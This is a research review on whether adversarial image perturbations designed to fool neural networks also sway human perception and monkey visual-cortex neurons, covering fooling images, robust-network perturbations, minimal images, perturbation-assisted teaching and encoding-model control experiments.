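Elsayed and colleagues believed that people with unlimited time would not make these mistakes, and suggested that feedback within the brain might protect them. Veerabadran and colleagues later repeated the cat and dog test online with 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with upright perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones, a difference similar to that under brief display. Since the effect doesn't depend on a brief display, it is weak evidence that feedback protects people. Veerabadran and colleagues suspect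 that such strong perturbations partly cover the regions that distinguish a cat from a dog, which may also explain some of the original effect.

### Guessing what a machine saw

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, used pictures that other researchers had made only to fool machines. Many were fooling images, abstract patterns that a search algorithm builds from scratch until a network confidently classifies them as an object. Their creators had described them as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". One consists of crossing red lines that a network labels "baseball". Fooling images are not strictly adversarial perturbations, because they do not start from a photograph that people recognise.

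Zhou and Firestone told participants that a machine had named each picture and asked them to guess its answer. In the first experiment, people saw 48 fooling images and chose between the machine's label and one taken at random from the other images. They picked the machine's label 74% of the time. Seven more experiments, most with about 200 people, used other questions and kinds of picture.

The second column of the table below gives the measure that Zhou and Firestone emphasised, the share of participants who agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated the average agreement in the third column from the same data.

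| Pictures and task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Fooling images: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Fooling images: guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Fooling images: "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |
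| Patterns like television static: find the one that matches a label | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits: name a digit other than the original | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch: two labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Three-dimensional objects with an altered surface: two labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

Many people can score above chance while agreeing with the machine on only a few pictures. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a person guessing at random agrees with the machine on about one picture. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of those who had exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% of participants would pass this test blindfolded. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with the machine on even half of the pictures.

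Agreement also varied greatly between patterns. One pattern looks like a chain-link fence, and most people chose that label. Others share a colour or a shape with several kinds of object, which lets people rule out some labels without recognising anything. For at least three quarters of the patterns, the label people chose most often differed from the machine's.

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own. In the first, they replaced the random alternatives with labels that also fitted the visible features. For a fluorescent orange curve that a network labels "volcano", they offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives. Average agreement over ten such patterns was 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. The network was over 99% confident in its answers, even with all 1,000 ImageNet labels available.

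How often people agreed with the network also depended on which patterns they saw. Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of five patterns for the same object looked most and least like it. A new group agreed with the network well above chance on the patterns chosen as most like the object and below chance on those chosen as least like it, although the network was equally confident about both. In another experiment, they made new patterns that looked like static and that networks trained on ImageNet classified confidently. People matched these patterns to objects no better than chance overall, and no single pattern was matched significantly above chance.

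Patterns that fool one network don't always fool another, so failure to fool people might mean little. The last experiment therefore used 20 patterns that nearly all of ten different networks labelled the same way. These patterns were no more meaningful to people, who again agreed with the networks well above chance when the alternatives were random, but slightly below chance when the alternatives fitted the patterns.

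Firestone reviewed the work of Dujmović and colleagues for the journal *eLife*, which published his signed comments. He argued that he and Zhou had only set out to refute the claim that the images were totally unrecognisable, and that average agreement was above chance in all their experiments. He also pointed out that Dujmović and colleagues had picked the competing labels because they seemed to fit, so it was unsurprising that other people thought so too. He accepted that people performed at chance on the new static-like patterns, but attributed this to the limits of human eyesight.

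The limits of human eyesight may well explain that case, since such patterns consist of very fine detail. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight cannot be the main explanation, because the same algorithm produces some patterns that people can interpret and others that they can't. Networks also fail on changes that are obvious to people, such as turning an object to an unusual pose.

The two groups' data are compatible. Many fooling images contain visible hints of the object named by the network's label, but people can rarely identify the object from those hints as the network does. Neither group tested subtle changes to ordinary photographs. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people would see a gibbon in the famous perturbed panda even if they had to choose, partly because such perturbations are often too small to change any pixel value on a monitor. Dujmović and colleagues noted that even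 the much stronger perturbations in the brief-display experiment lowered people's accuracy by less than 10 percentage points.

### Small perturbations with unlimited viewing time

Veerabadran and colleagues, including several researchers from the brief-display experiment, removed the time limit and reduced the maximum perturbation to 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels out of 255. People then make few errors when they classify a single picture, even at 16 levels, so error rates might not reveal a weak influence. The researchers instead showed two versions of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. Both versions show the same scene, so only the perturbations can favour one of them.

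The researchers computed the perturbations using six networks at once. While doing so, they repeatedly rotated, shifted and rescaled the picture so that the perturbations would still work on different screens and at different viewing distances. They again blurred the networks' input to imitate the eye, but did not find that this reliably strengthened the effect on people. Each participant answered 96 questions online, plus eight with obvious answers to identify people who were not paying attention.

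Three experiments followed this plan, each with different pairs of pictures. In one, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph, for example of a cat. One perturbation raised the networks' confidence in "cat" and the other lowered it. Averaged over all budgets, people chose the version with the higher network confidence about 53% to 55% of the time (again a 95% confidence interval). Which version looks more like a cat is a natural question, but raising the networks' confidence might sharpen the picture and lowering it might blur it, and people may think that a sharper cat looks more like a cat.

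The next experiment, with 396 people, used photographs that did not show the category people were asked about. For example, one version of a photograph of an omelette had a perturbation towards "cat", and the other had the same perturbation flipped from left to right, so the amount and texture of the change were identical. This is a stricter control than turning the perturbation upside down, because the left and right halves of a photograph usually resemble each other more than the top and bottom do. People chose the version with the unflipped perturbation about 55% to 57% of the time.

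This control is also incomplete. A perturbation can be easier to see in one position than in another, so people might pick whichever picture looks more distorted. A separate test confirmed that the unflipped perturbations looked more distorted, although Veerabadran and colleagues report evidence that people had not based their choices on this.

The last of the three experiments, with 389 people, used two target categories. One version of the omelette picture was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People were asked to choose the more cat-like picture in some blocks of questions and the more truck-like one in others. Anyone who always preferred the sharper or more distorted version would be right on one question and wrong on the other, averaging 50%. People made the predicted choice about 55% to 57% of the time, so their answers depended on the category in the question.

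The remaining difficulty is that the question is odd. Participants may differ in what they think it means for an omelette to look like a cat, and with unlimited time some may search the pictures for anything resembling fur or ears. But a search can only succeed if the perturbation contains something cat-like that people can detect, so this explanation still requires some sensitivity shared by people and networks. It is still unclear whether people sense the pattern at a glance or find it by inspection.

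The bias appeared for all four categories or pairs of categories in each experiment, and it grew with the budget. Veerabadran and colleagues found no sign that a few unusual pictures produced it, or that it was stronger for conspicuous perturbations, such as a texture added to a plain sky. They also compared people's choices with those of a network they had not used to compute the perturbations. Pictures that swayed this network more also tended to sway people more, but the correlations were low, between 0.13 and 0.29.

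Even with a budget of 2 levels, the bias was statistically significant in all three experiments. In the experiment with two target categories, where chance was 50%, people made the predicted choice on about 52% of trials at this budget, and a network under a transfer attack made it on 85.3%.

Some of this difference has little to do with vision. Inattentive participants answer at random, which pulls the average towards 50%, but Veerabadran and colleagues consider this a minor factor. The tested network is also more similar to the networks the perturbations were made for than a brain is. Even allowing for both, the effect on people is very small. A person whose true rate of predicted choices is 52% would have to answer about 2,500 questions before the result was likely to be two standard errors above chance. The experiment could detect the bias only because it combined the answers of hundreds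 of people.

### Convolutional and self-attention networks

Perturbations might affect people more when they come from a network that processes images more like people do. Veerabadran and colleagues compared convolutional networks with self-attention networks. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in the image, a design partly inspired by the visual cortex. A self-attention network divides the image into patches and can combine information from distant patches at every stage. They trained both types on the same data, and the two were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 86.3% and 86.6%.

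They first repeated the experiment with two target categories, using perturbations from convolutional and self-attention networks separately. People made the predicted choice 51.5% of the time with perturbations from the convolutional networks and 52.5% with those from the self-attention networks. Both rates were significantly above chance, but the difference between them was not quite significant (p = 0.062).

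People showed a much clearer preference when they compared the two types of perturbation directly. Another 396 people saw two versions of a photograph, one perturbed by a self-attention network and the other by a convolutional network, both towards the same category and with a budget of 16 levels. They reliably judged the self-attention version to be more like the target. The difference was about 0.9 standard deviations, compared with about 0.2 for the biases at a budget of 2 levels. The self-attention perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and people tended to prefer them more when the perturbations had stronger edges. The self-attention network also relied somewhat more on shape, scoring 46.9% on a test of shape against texture, compared with 41.7% for the convolutional network.

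Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that self-attention networks may represent images more as people do. But their direct comparison lacks the control that made the earlier experiment convincing. Both versions of each image had the same target, so a person who preferred stronger edges would have chosen the self-attention version whatever the question. The two types of network hardly differed in the experiment that did control for this. The evidence is stronger that perturbations made for either type influence people, which matters for the later question of whether shared sensitivity requires a brain-like design.

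### People's choices shift, but they still see the same object

The experiments with unlimited viewing show that human vision picks up some of the signal in these perturbations, but not that people see a different object. In *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) write that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary, and that people still see the original object clearly when a network no longer identifies it. A forced choice can reveal information too weak for a person to notice or report with any confidence.

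Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. For example, a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. People can keep these two judgements apart, whereas a standard classifier must give the best available label in either case. The question of which of two omelettes is more cat-like is about resemblance, so people's answers can show a slight resemblance to a cat even though everyone sees an omelette.

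The results therefore don't refute the crocodile conjecture of Wichmann and Geirhos. A budget of 2 levels and unlimited viewing meet its conditions, but refuting it would also require people to choose the wrong category over the original one. When Veerabadran and colleagues had people classify single pictures, they nearly always chose the original category, even with a budget eight times as large. *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* also finds that people's category reports are highly stable under small perturbations from standard networks, but not under those from robust networks.

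The clearest contrary report is *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, which finds that people often misclassify CIFAR-10 pictures after common attacks, including pictures that fool the best available networks. These pictures are very small, so they give people little detail even before an attack, and fooling the most robust networks may require changes that people can also see. The result therefore doesn't apply to full-size photographs with faint perturbations computed on standard networks.

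Some descriptions of the work make the effect sound larger than it is. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who worked on both the 2018 and the 2023 experiments, says in his talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* that adversarial examples transfer from image models to the human brain. He connects this with his fear that AI will allow targeted manipulation of people. "Transfer" correctly describes the direction of the effect, but it could suggest that people make the same mistakes as networks, which they rarely do.

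Veerabadran and colleagues raise the more specific concern that a weak influence on each person could add up across a population, for example if someone altered a photograph to make a politician look more trustworthy. They tested only categories of objects, so their data can't establish whether such an attack would work. A shift of 2 points in a choice between two nearly identical pictures also doesn't mean that 2% of people would change a real decision. People rarely make such comparisons outside the laboratory, and the obvious content of a picture usually matters far more than a faint pattern in it.

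A transfer attack gives only a lower bound on people's sensitivity, so the small effect doesn't establish that human vision is stable. Choices are also a coarse measure. *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images* compares people with networks using brain imaging, which can detect responses that don't change what a person chooses.

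## Perturbations found with robust networks, shown to people

Perturbations computed on standard networks shift people's choices only slightly. If noise in human eyes and neurons is the reason, perturbations computed on robust networks should shift them more. Gaziv and colleagues tested this in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* and found a very large effect. At the main limit they set on perturbation size, people usually no longer named the animal in the original photograph. Researchers disagree about whether such a perturbation still counts as small or simply adds a different animal to the picture.

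### Nine animals and four networks

Gaziv and colleagues used photographs from a subset of ImageNet with nine familiar categories: dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs and insects. They used four ResNet-50 networks, one with standard training and three with adversarial training at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. On each network they computed untargeted perturbations and perturbations targeted at each of the eight categories other than the photograph's own.

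They recruited 119 people online. Each picture appeared at the centre of gaze for 200 milliseconds, with no mask before or after it. After a blank screen, nine labelled buttons appeared in a ring, in a new order every time, and people could take as long as they liked to choose. The circles and triangles mixed in among the photographs gave an estimate of γ, the share of trials on which a person answered at random. If that person chose a category with measured frequency p̂, the corrected frequency is

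p = (p̂ − γ/9) / (1 − γ)

The correction made little difference, because γ was zero for the median participant and averaged 4.9%.

The most effective perturbations came from the network trained with a budget of 3. At a norm of 30, its untargeted perturbations made people choose a category other than the original on about 90% of trials, compared with an error rate of 11.6% on unaltered photographs. Perturbations of the same norm from the standard network had almost no effect. But someone guessing at random among the nine buttons would miss the original category 89% of the time. The 90% figure is therefore consistent with people seeing either a different animal or no recognisable animal.

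The targeted perturbations are more informative. At a norm of 30, people chose the target category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. The 11% figure overstates how often they would choose that category without the perturbation, because people rarely guess when a photograph is clear. On unaltered photographs, they chose each of the eight wrong categories about 1.5% of the time on average.

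The choice of starting picture mattered little. The rate was 51% for photographs of the same animals from outside ImageNet and 55% for arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media. It was 70% when the starting picture was random static, although for some targets the results often looked unconvincing. Gaziv and colleagues also pushed pictures towards animals outside the original nine, such as koalas and zebras, by making the network's internal response to the picture match its average response to 60 photographs of the new animal. This also worked, but less well. Perturbations towards two categories at once, such as "frog" and "bird", partly succeeded in splitting people's answers between the two.

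Adversarial training with a larger budget did not always produce a network whose perturbations affected people more. The network trained with a budget of 1 gave much weaker effects than the one trained with 3, and the one trained with 10 also disrupted people less than the one trained with 3 at any given norm. Gaziv and colleagues estimated that people started to choose the target more than 10% of the time at a perturbation budget of 9 for the network trained with 3, and 11 for the one trained with 10. With the standard network, people never chose the target that often.

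A perturbation with a norm of 30 is ten times as large as those used to train the best of these networks, and robust networks also change their answers at this size. People needed perturbations about twice as large as a second robust network did to be disrupted at the same rate. Some of that difference may only reflect the similarity between the two networks.

### Is a norm of 30 small?

In *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, Gaziv and colleagues count a perturbation norm of 30 as small because random noise up to that norm raised people's error rate only from 11.6% to 13.4%, a difference well within the margin of error.

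A norm of 30 is large by other standards. In pilot data from *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025), a brain-imaging study, a norm of 5 was below the threshold at which people detect the added pattern. The crocodile test of Wichmann and Geirhos allows a norm of at most 3.9. Targeted perturbations began to sway people at a norm of 9, more than twice that limit, so this experiment doesn't refute the crocodile conjecture either.

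A more basic objection is that a perturbation within a budget of 30 can change what an image actually shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replace the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 19. A person who answers "pineapple" has not been fooled. In another photograph, a strawberry replaces a hermit crab, at a norm of 22. Random noise of the same norm is practically invisible in both photographs.

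This is possible because a perturbation with a norm of 30 can change every value in a patch of 69 by 69 pixels by a quarter of its range. Such a patch covers about a tenth of the picture, which is enough room for a small animal.

Tramèr and colleagues use this to separate two kinds of failure. Let O(x) be the label people give picture x. A network is too sensitive if a small change to the picture changes the network's label but not O. It is too invariant if a change to the picture changes O but not the network's label. For each picture, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that turns it into a picture of something else. A network that keeps its label under every change up to a size larger than ε* must be too invariant, because it will still label the picture "goldfinch" after a change has turned it into a picture of a pineapple.

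Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten digits, letting each pixel value change by up to 0.4. One of the researchers altered digits by hand within that limit, and 40 people labelled the results alongside unaltered digits. For 88% of the handmade changes, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit. The same was true of 37% of the changes made by an automatic method. The researchers then tested a network mathematically proven to be at least 87% accurate under any perturbation of this size. Its labels matched the people's on only 12% of the handmade digits, because it tended to keep the original label where they correctly saw a new digit.

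A better measure of distance would not solve this problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a measure that always puts pictures with the same label closer together than pictures with different labels is as hard as building a perfect recogniser. Any fixed limit on perturbation size will therefore be too strict for some pictures and too loose for others.

The best reply to the objection is that most changes of norm 30 don't have this effect. Besides random noise, Gaziv and colleagues tried blending each photograph with one from the target category until the change used up the budget. People almost never chose the target category for these blends, so the perturbations made with the robust network use the same budget much more efficiently.

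However, neither comparison rules out repainting, because blending is a poor way to put a pineapple in a picture and nobody would expect noise to do it. Gaziv and colleagues did not include a stricter control, in which a skilled illustrator would get the same photographs, targets and budget. Their results are still more general than the pineapple example, because they picked photographs at random and pushed each one towards all eight other categories. Tramèr and colleagues chose their two photographs to make a point, although they expect such changes in any collection of images that contains small objects.

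The most plausible explanation is that the search redraws the animal with small changes, reusing what is already in the photograph. If so, a person who answers "crab" is describing the picture correctly, and the answer is "wrong" only in that it differs from the original label. The experiment still shows that the boundaries between people's categories lie much closer to ordinary photographs than tests with noise or blending suggest, which is roughly what the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues about natural images predicts. But it did not find people making the kind of error a standard network makes when it calls a picture a crocodile although everybody can see that it shows bananas.

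Gaziv and colleagues call the nearby pictures "wormholes" between categories. They leave open whether every photograph has one, whether wormholes lead to every category, and whether different people share them. The 60% success rate suggests that the network could not find a way from some photographs to some of the targets within the budget. Researchers have also used robust networks to find perturbations that strongly affect single neural sites in monkeys. But Reznik and colleagues caution that a partial correspondence between networks and brains can produce such effects, so the effects don't prove that the two divide pictures into categories in the same way.

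### Longer viewing

People might recognize the original animal if they could look for longer than 200 milliseconds. The researchers tested this with untargeted perturbations at a norm of 20 and display times from 17 to 800 milliseconds. The effect was about as strong at 800 milliseconds as at 200, and the same or modestly stronger at the shortest times.

People can move their eyes around a picture in 800 milliseconds, so this result is good evidence that the perturbations don't only exploit a first glimpse. The test didn't include targeted perturbations or the full norm of 30, so it supports the 60% figure only indirectly. The result also makes repainting more plausible, because extra time helps people correct a mistaken first impression but wouldn't change what they see if the picture now really looks like a crab.

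### Pictures that defeat the most robust networks

The same disagreement appears with much smaller pictures. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* used the 2,629 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images that its best network misclassified under ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255. Three people classified the attacked versions, said whether their confidence was high or low, and then classified the originals. GPT-4, a model from 2023, also classified the attacked versions.

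People classified about 64% of the attacked pictures correctly, and GPT-4 classified 44% correctly. Assuming people would also have been right about every attacked picture that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be about 90%. Separately fitted curves that predict how robust accuracy grows with more data and larger networks also level off near 90%. The researchers conclude that no person or network can reach 100% on this test, because the attack sometimes changes what the picture shows.

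The attack caused only part of the gap between 90% and 100%, though probably more than half. The pictures are tiny and often unclear, and people also misclassified more than a tenth of the original versions of these 2,629 pictures. All three people belonged to the research team. However, this was a transfer attack, so it gives only a lower bound on how often people can be misled.

The researchers labelled 727 of the attacked pictures "invalid". A valid picture needed one person to answer correctly with high confidence, or any two of the four classifiers (the three people and GPT-4) to answer correctly. In 39% of the invalid pictures, about 280, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. These are the closest this research comes to a mistake shared by people and a network. One caption presents such pictures as a sign of brittleness in human vision, which is hard to reconcile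 with the paper's main argument that they no longer fit their labels and that benchmarks should leave them out.

Which of these descriptions is right depends on how the correct answer is defined. If the correct answer is what the attacker's original photograph showed, people were fooled. Defining it as what people see in the final picture is too strict to be useful on its own, because people then can't be wrong as a group, and no experiment could find an adversarial perturbation that works on most people. A practical compromise is to look for changes so slight that people shown both versions side by side would agree that nothing important had changed, but that still alter their answer when they see one version alone. None of the experiments with robust networks has produced such a case.

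### Minimal images

Researchers found one kind of abrupt failure in people without using any network. Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, cropped photographs or lowered their resolution step by step until more than half of the participants could no longer name the object. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* describes the gap they measured as the share of people who recognised the smallest recognisable crop minus the share who recognised the largest unrecognisable one. The average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for computer vision systems tested on the same crops.

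This is a rare example of a search that used people's answers. It was possible because each step offered only a few options and the researchers had thousands of participants, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Less than Meets the Eye*. A search over 150,528 pixel values would need far more participants.

The large gap for people partly results from how Ullman and colleagues chose the crops. They stopped cropping exactly where human recognition collapsed, and there is no reason a machine should fail at the same point. Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, found that similar drops are common in networks and much more pronounced than in people. In many cases a network recognised one crop but failed on another that differed by a single row or column of pixels. These crops were often larger than the smallest people can recognise.

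Minimal images show that human recognition can fail suddenly rather than gradually. But they aren't adversarial perturbations in the sense used for photographs of bananas, because the starting image is already a fragment that people can barely recognise, and the next crop removes some of the little information left. A person looking at the whole photograph is far from the point where recognition fails.

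### Using the perturbations to teach

If robust networks find patterns that people use, the same method should also be able to make pictures easier for people to categorize. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), including Gaziv and DiCarlo, perturbed each photograph to raise a robust network's score for the correct category.

The first experiment used photographs of 16 kinds of animal, each shown for 17 milliseconds. People's accuracy was 75% on the original photographs and rose with the size of the perturbation allowed, reaching 84% at a norm of 20. Three ordinary ways of improving contrast and lighting gave no significant benefit, although they changed the photographs more, with average norms between 26 and 106. The network's score for the correct category on an unaltered photograph also helped to predict whether people would categorize it correctly.

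Talbot and colleagues then taught beginners to tell apart four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, or benign and precancerous colon tissue. Each person saw 128 training pictures, for up to 10 seconds each, and learned the correct answer after every response. The test used 40 new, unaltered pictures without feedback. In the assisted groups, training began with perturbed versions of pictures that the network scored as easy, with a perturbation norm of 8. The norm halved after each block of 16 pictures, and the pictures became harder. The last two blocks were ordinary training.

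| Task | Accuracy if guessing | Ordinary training | Assisted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moths | 25% | 47% | 60% |
| Skin lesions | 25% | 38% | 47% |

Across the three tasks, the assisted groups' margin above chance was 33% to 72% larger, and they finished the same number of training pictures in 20% to 23% less time. The 72% increase, for skin lesions, was only from about 13 percentage points to about 22. Most comparisons had about 30 people per group.

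Perturbing the pictures without selecting easy ones gave most of the improvement, with 58% correct on moths and 45% on skin lesions. The full method was faster but not significantly more accurate. When the perturbed pictures appeared in shuffled order, accuracy fell to 53% on moths and 39% on skin lesions, and the skin lesion result was not significantly better than with ordinary training.

These results bear on the dispute about perturbation size. A perturbation with a norm of 8 changes each value by an average of about 5 levels out of 255, and the learners saw even weaker ones for most of their training. Perturbations this small can't make people see one animal as another, but they can strengthen features that distinguish the categories, such as the spots on a moth's wings. The learners also did better on unaltered pictures, so what they learned must have been present in real moths and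 lesions. This is the strongest evidence that robust networks find patterns meaningful to people, and it doesn't depend on treating anyone's answer as a mistake.

The method can also mislead learners. Strong perturbations made benign moles look like smooth, uniform blobs, which exaggerates a real difference from melanoma but hides how varied moles are. Most of the skin photographs came from people with pale skin, so the perturbations may make a lesion look more like melanoma as it appears on pale skin. Talbot and colleagues warn that learners could absorb this bias, and want it studied before anyone uses the method to train doctors.

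## Recordings from visual cortex

Targeted perturbations generated with robust networks began to influence people's answers at an ℓ2 norm of about 9. But a smaller perturbation might change the activity of many neurons without changing the answer, so several groups have recorded from the visual cortex of monkeys looking at perturbed photographs. They found that neurons in inferior temporal (IT) cortex respond to perturbations that people can barely detect, which makes it harder to explain why recognition is so stable.

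### Changing the response of a single site

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, set out to find the largest change that a small perturbation can cause at one neural site, meaning one electrode that usually picks up several neighbouring neurons. They counted the spikes, the electrical impulses with which neurons signal, from 70 to 170 milliseconds after a picture appeared. If r(x) is the response to picture x, the site's sensitivity at a budget of ε is

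s(x, ε) = max |r(x) − r(x + δ)|, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

They averaged this over many photographs and divided the average by σ, the standard deviation of the site's responses to unaltered photographs. A result of 1 means that the perturbation changes the response by σ on average. Dividing by σ also lets us compare a site, which responds in spikes per second, with a unit in an artificial network, whose output has an arbitrary scale.

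As in the experiments on people, the search had to run on a model. Guo and colleagues used a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 2. They attached 21 outputs to one of its late layers, one for each IT site they wanted to predict. They chose this network and layer from many candidates because the combination scored best on each of three separate tests of similarity to IT.

The experiment then repeated a daily cycle for six days. The researchers ran projected gradient descent on the model to find, for each site and photograph, the perturbation with the largest predicted effect in either direction. A monkey with electrodes in IT saw the original and perturbed photographs in shuffled order, for 100 milliseconds each. The researchers retrained the whole model on the recorded responses and used it to perturb new photographs the next day. On the first day, the model's outputs had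 random weights, so the perturbations didn't target any real site. From the second day to the sixth, the effect of perturbations with a norm of 1 grew 2.7-fold.

Neural noise could have inflated these numbers. A neuron responds slightly differently each time it receives the same input, so the average absolute difference between two responses is above zero even if a perturbation does nothing. Guo and colleagues avoided this by using the previous day's model to predict whether each response would rise or fall. They counted changes in the predicted direction as positive and changes in the opposite direction as negative. Noise then cancels out on average, and every wrong prediction lowers the estimate.

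All 21 sites were sensitive to small perturbations, and the effect grew significantly at each site as the perturbation norm rose from 1 to 10. At three sites, the researchers recorded extra responses to 100 photographs and saw the same growth for most of the photographs. The sites are therefore sensitive to small changes in nearly any picture, as artificial networks are.

The most striking result is that perturbations can override a site's preference for particular objects. Neuroscientists have long described IT neurons by the kinds of object that make them fire most. For 17 sites, Guo and colleagues took photographs from whichever of ImageNet's 1,000 categories the site responded to least, and perturbed them to raise the response. The response overtook the site's average for its favourite category at an average norm of 4.0, with a standard deviation of 1.6 between sites. At a norm of 10,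 it averaged 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the favourites. The altered pictures usually didn't look like the favourite category. A site that fires most for faces in a collection of ordinary photographs therefore may not be a face detector.

To test how visible the perturbations were, the researchers showed 50 people two pictures in quick succession and asked whether they were identical. At a perturbation norm of 1, people were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the pictures were different photographs, they were right 97.4% of the time, so they were paying attention.

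The 51% figure doesn't apply to the larger perturbations that overturned the sites' preferences. The best evidence on those is the pilot data in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, where perturbations with a norm of 5 were below the detection threshold. If the same is true of the perturbations in the monkey experiment, a change that people don't notice can make an IT site respond to its least preferred objects as it normally does to its most preferred ones.

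### The comparison with robust networks

Guo and colleagues measured the units of artificial networks in the same way, using the last layer before the output. In a standard ResNet-50, perturbations changed the average unit's activation by more than ten times its normal spread. The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive. But units in two robust networks, trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. This result is the basis for the title's claim that such networks may already match biology.

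For each network unit, the researchers had the weights and took the best of 100 searches, but for each IT site they had only an approximate model, so their estimate of IT sensitivity is a lower bound. Apart from sampling error, a better attack could only strengthen the conclusion that IT sites are at least as sensitive as robust units, but it would shrink the IT sites' tenfold advantage over the standard network. The estimate had improved steadily over the six days, so more days might have raised it further. Because the model was itself a robust network, the search favoured patterns that robust networks use and could easily have missed other kinds of weak points.

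More days of recording wouldn't solve some problems with the comparison. The data come from 21 sites in one monkey. Guo and colleagues also treat IT as roughly equivalent to the last layer before a network's output, but an earlier layer matched IT best in their own tests, and sensitivity may differ between layers.

Each site also combines the responses of multiple neurons. Suppose that k neighbouring neurons respond alike to natural pictures but each is most sensitive to a different perturbation. Adding up their responses multiplies the normal spread by k, but multiplies the effect of the best perturbation by only √k, so the site would look √k times as stable as its neurons. A site could instead look less stable than its neurons if they were most sensitive to the same perturbation but responded differently to natural pictures, though that seems less likely for close neighbours.

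A network's answer depends on thousands of units together, so its sensitivity can differ from that of single units. The experiment shows that individual IT sites are no steadier than individual units of a robust network, but a monkey might still recognise perturbed objects better than the network does.

### Why equally accurate models differ as guides for an attack

The estimates for IT depend heavily on the model that guides the search. This encoding model predicts a neuron's response as a weighted sum of the features that a trained network computes from a picture. Many networks predict responses to ordinary photographs almost equally well, so for years there was little reason to prefer one over another. But the choice of network matters a great deal when researchers use the model to change the neuron's response.

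Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, compared a standard ResNet-50 with a robust one. They fitted both models to the responses of IT sites in two monkeys shown 800 photographs. At many sites, the two models predicted responses to new photographs almost equally well. They then selected the five most reliable sites in each monkey. For each site and each model, they altered ten photographs in eleven steps, from versions predicted to suppress the response to versions predicted to enhance it. The next day they showed each monkey the pictures made for its own sites.

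The responses followed the robust model's steps closely, with an average correlation of 0.855 in the first monkey and 0.711 in the second. For the standard model, the correlations were 0.470 and 0.308. The researchers also made pictures for which one model predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression. For these pictures, only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the recordings. According to *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli* (2025), pictures that raised the standard model's prediction and lowered the robust model's reduced the neurons' firing.

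The pictures offer a clue to the cause. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (2025), a second abstract on the experiment, describes the robust model's changes as mostly strengthening connected contours, such as the curves of a face, while the standard model's changes mostly altered textures such as fur. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reports a similar outcome from a larger experiment, with recordings from five macaques in IT and two earlier areas and encoding models built on ten networks. Adversarially trained networks controlled the neurons most consistently, whether they were convolutional or based on self-attention. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Prince and colleagues for the same advantage.

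Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain how a good predictor can be a poor guide. Suppose that a neuron's true response is a weighted sum of uncorrelated features, with weights wₖ, and that the fitted model has weights ŵₖ. The errors in the weights add this much to the average squared error of the predictions:

Σₖ λₖ (ŵₖ − wₖ)²

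Here λₖ is the variance of feature k across natural pictures. If a feature hardly varies, its weight can be badly wrong with almost no effect on predictions for those pictures. An attack, however, changes each feature in proportion to its fitted weight, even when that weight is large by mistake.

Ordinary regression makes its largest errors in the weights of these features. With n pictures and a noise variance of v, the expected squared error in the weight of feature k is about v/(nλₖ). For example, suppose a neuron responds to one coarse feature, with a variance of 1 and a true weight of 1, but does not respond to 100 fine features, each with a variance of 0.0001. After 800 pictures with a noise variance of 1, the fitted weight of each fine feature will typically be wrong by about 3.5. The model's predictions would still correlate at about 0.94 with the neuron's noise-free response. But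 the vector of mistaken weights is about 35 times as long as the correct weight, so a step along the fitted weights changes the neuron's response only about 3% as much as a step of the same size along the coarse feature.

This also fits two other findings that Wang and colleagues list. Models that fail at control tend to add fine detail, which varies little in natural pictures. Some of these models can still predict which pictures made with other models will drive a neuron. That makes sense if the better models mainly change features that vary a lot in natural pictures, because the poor models' weights for those features are roughly right.

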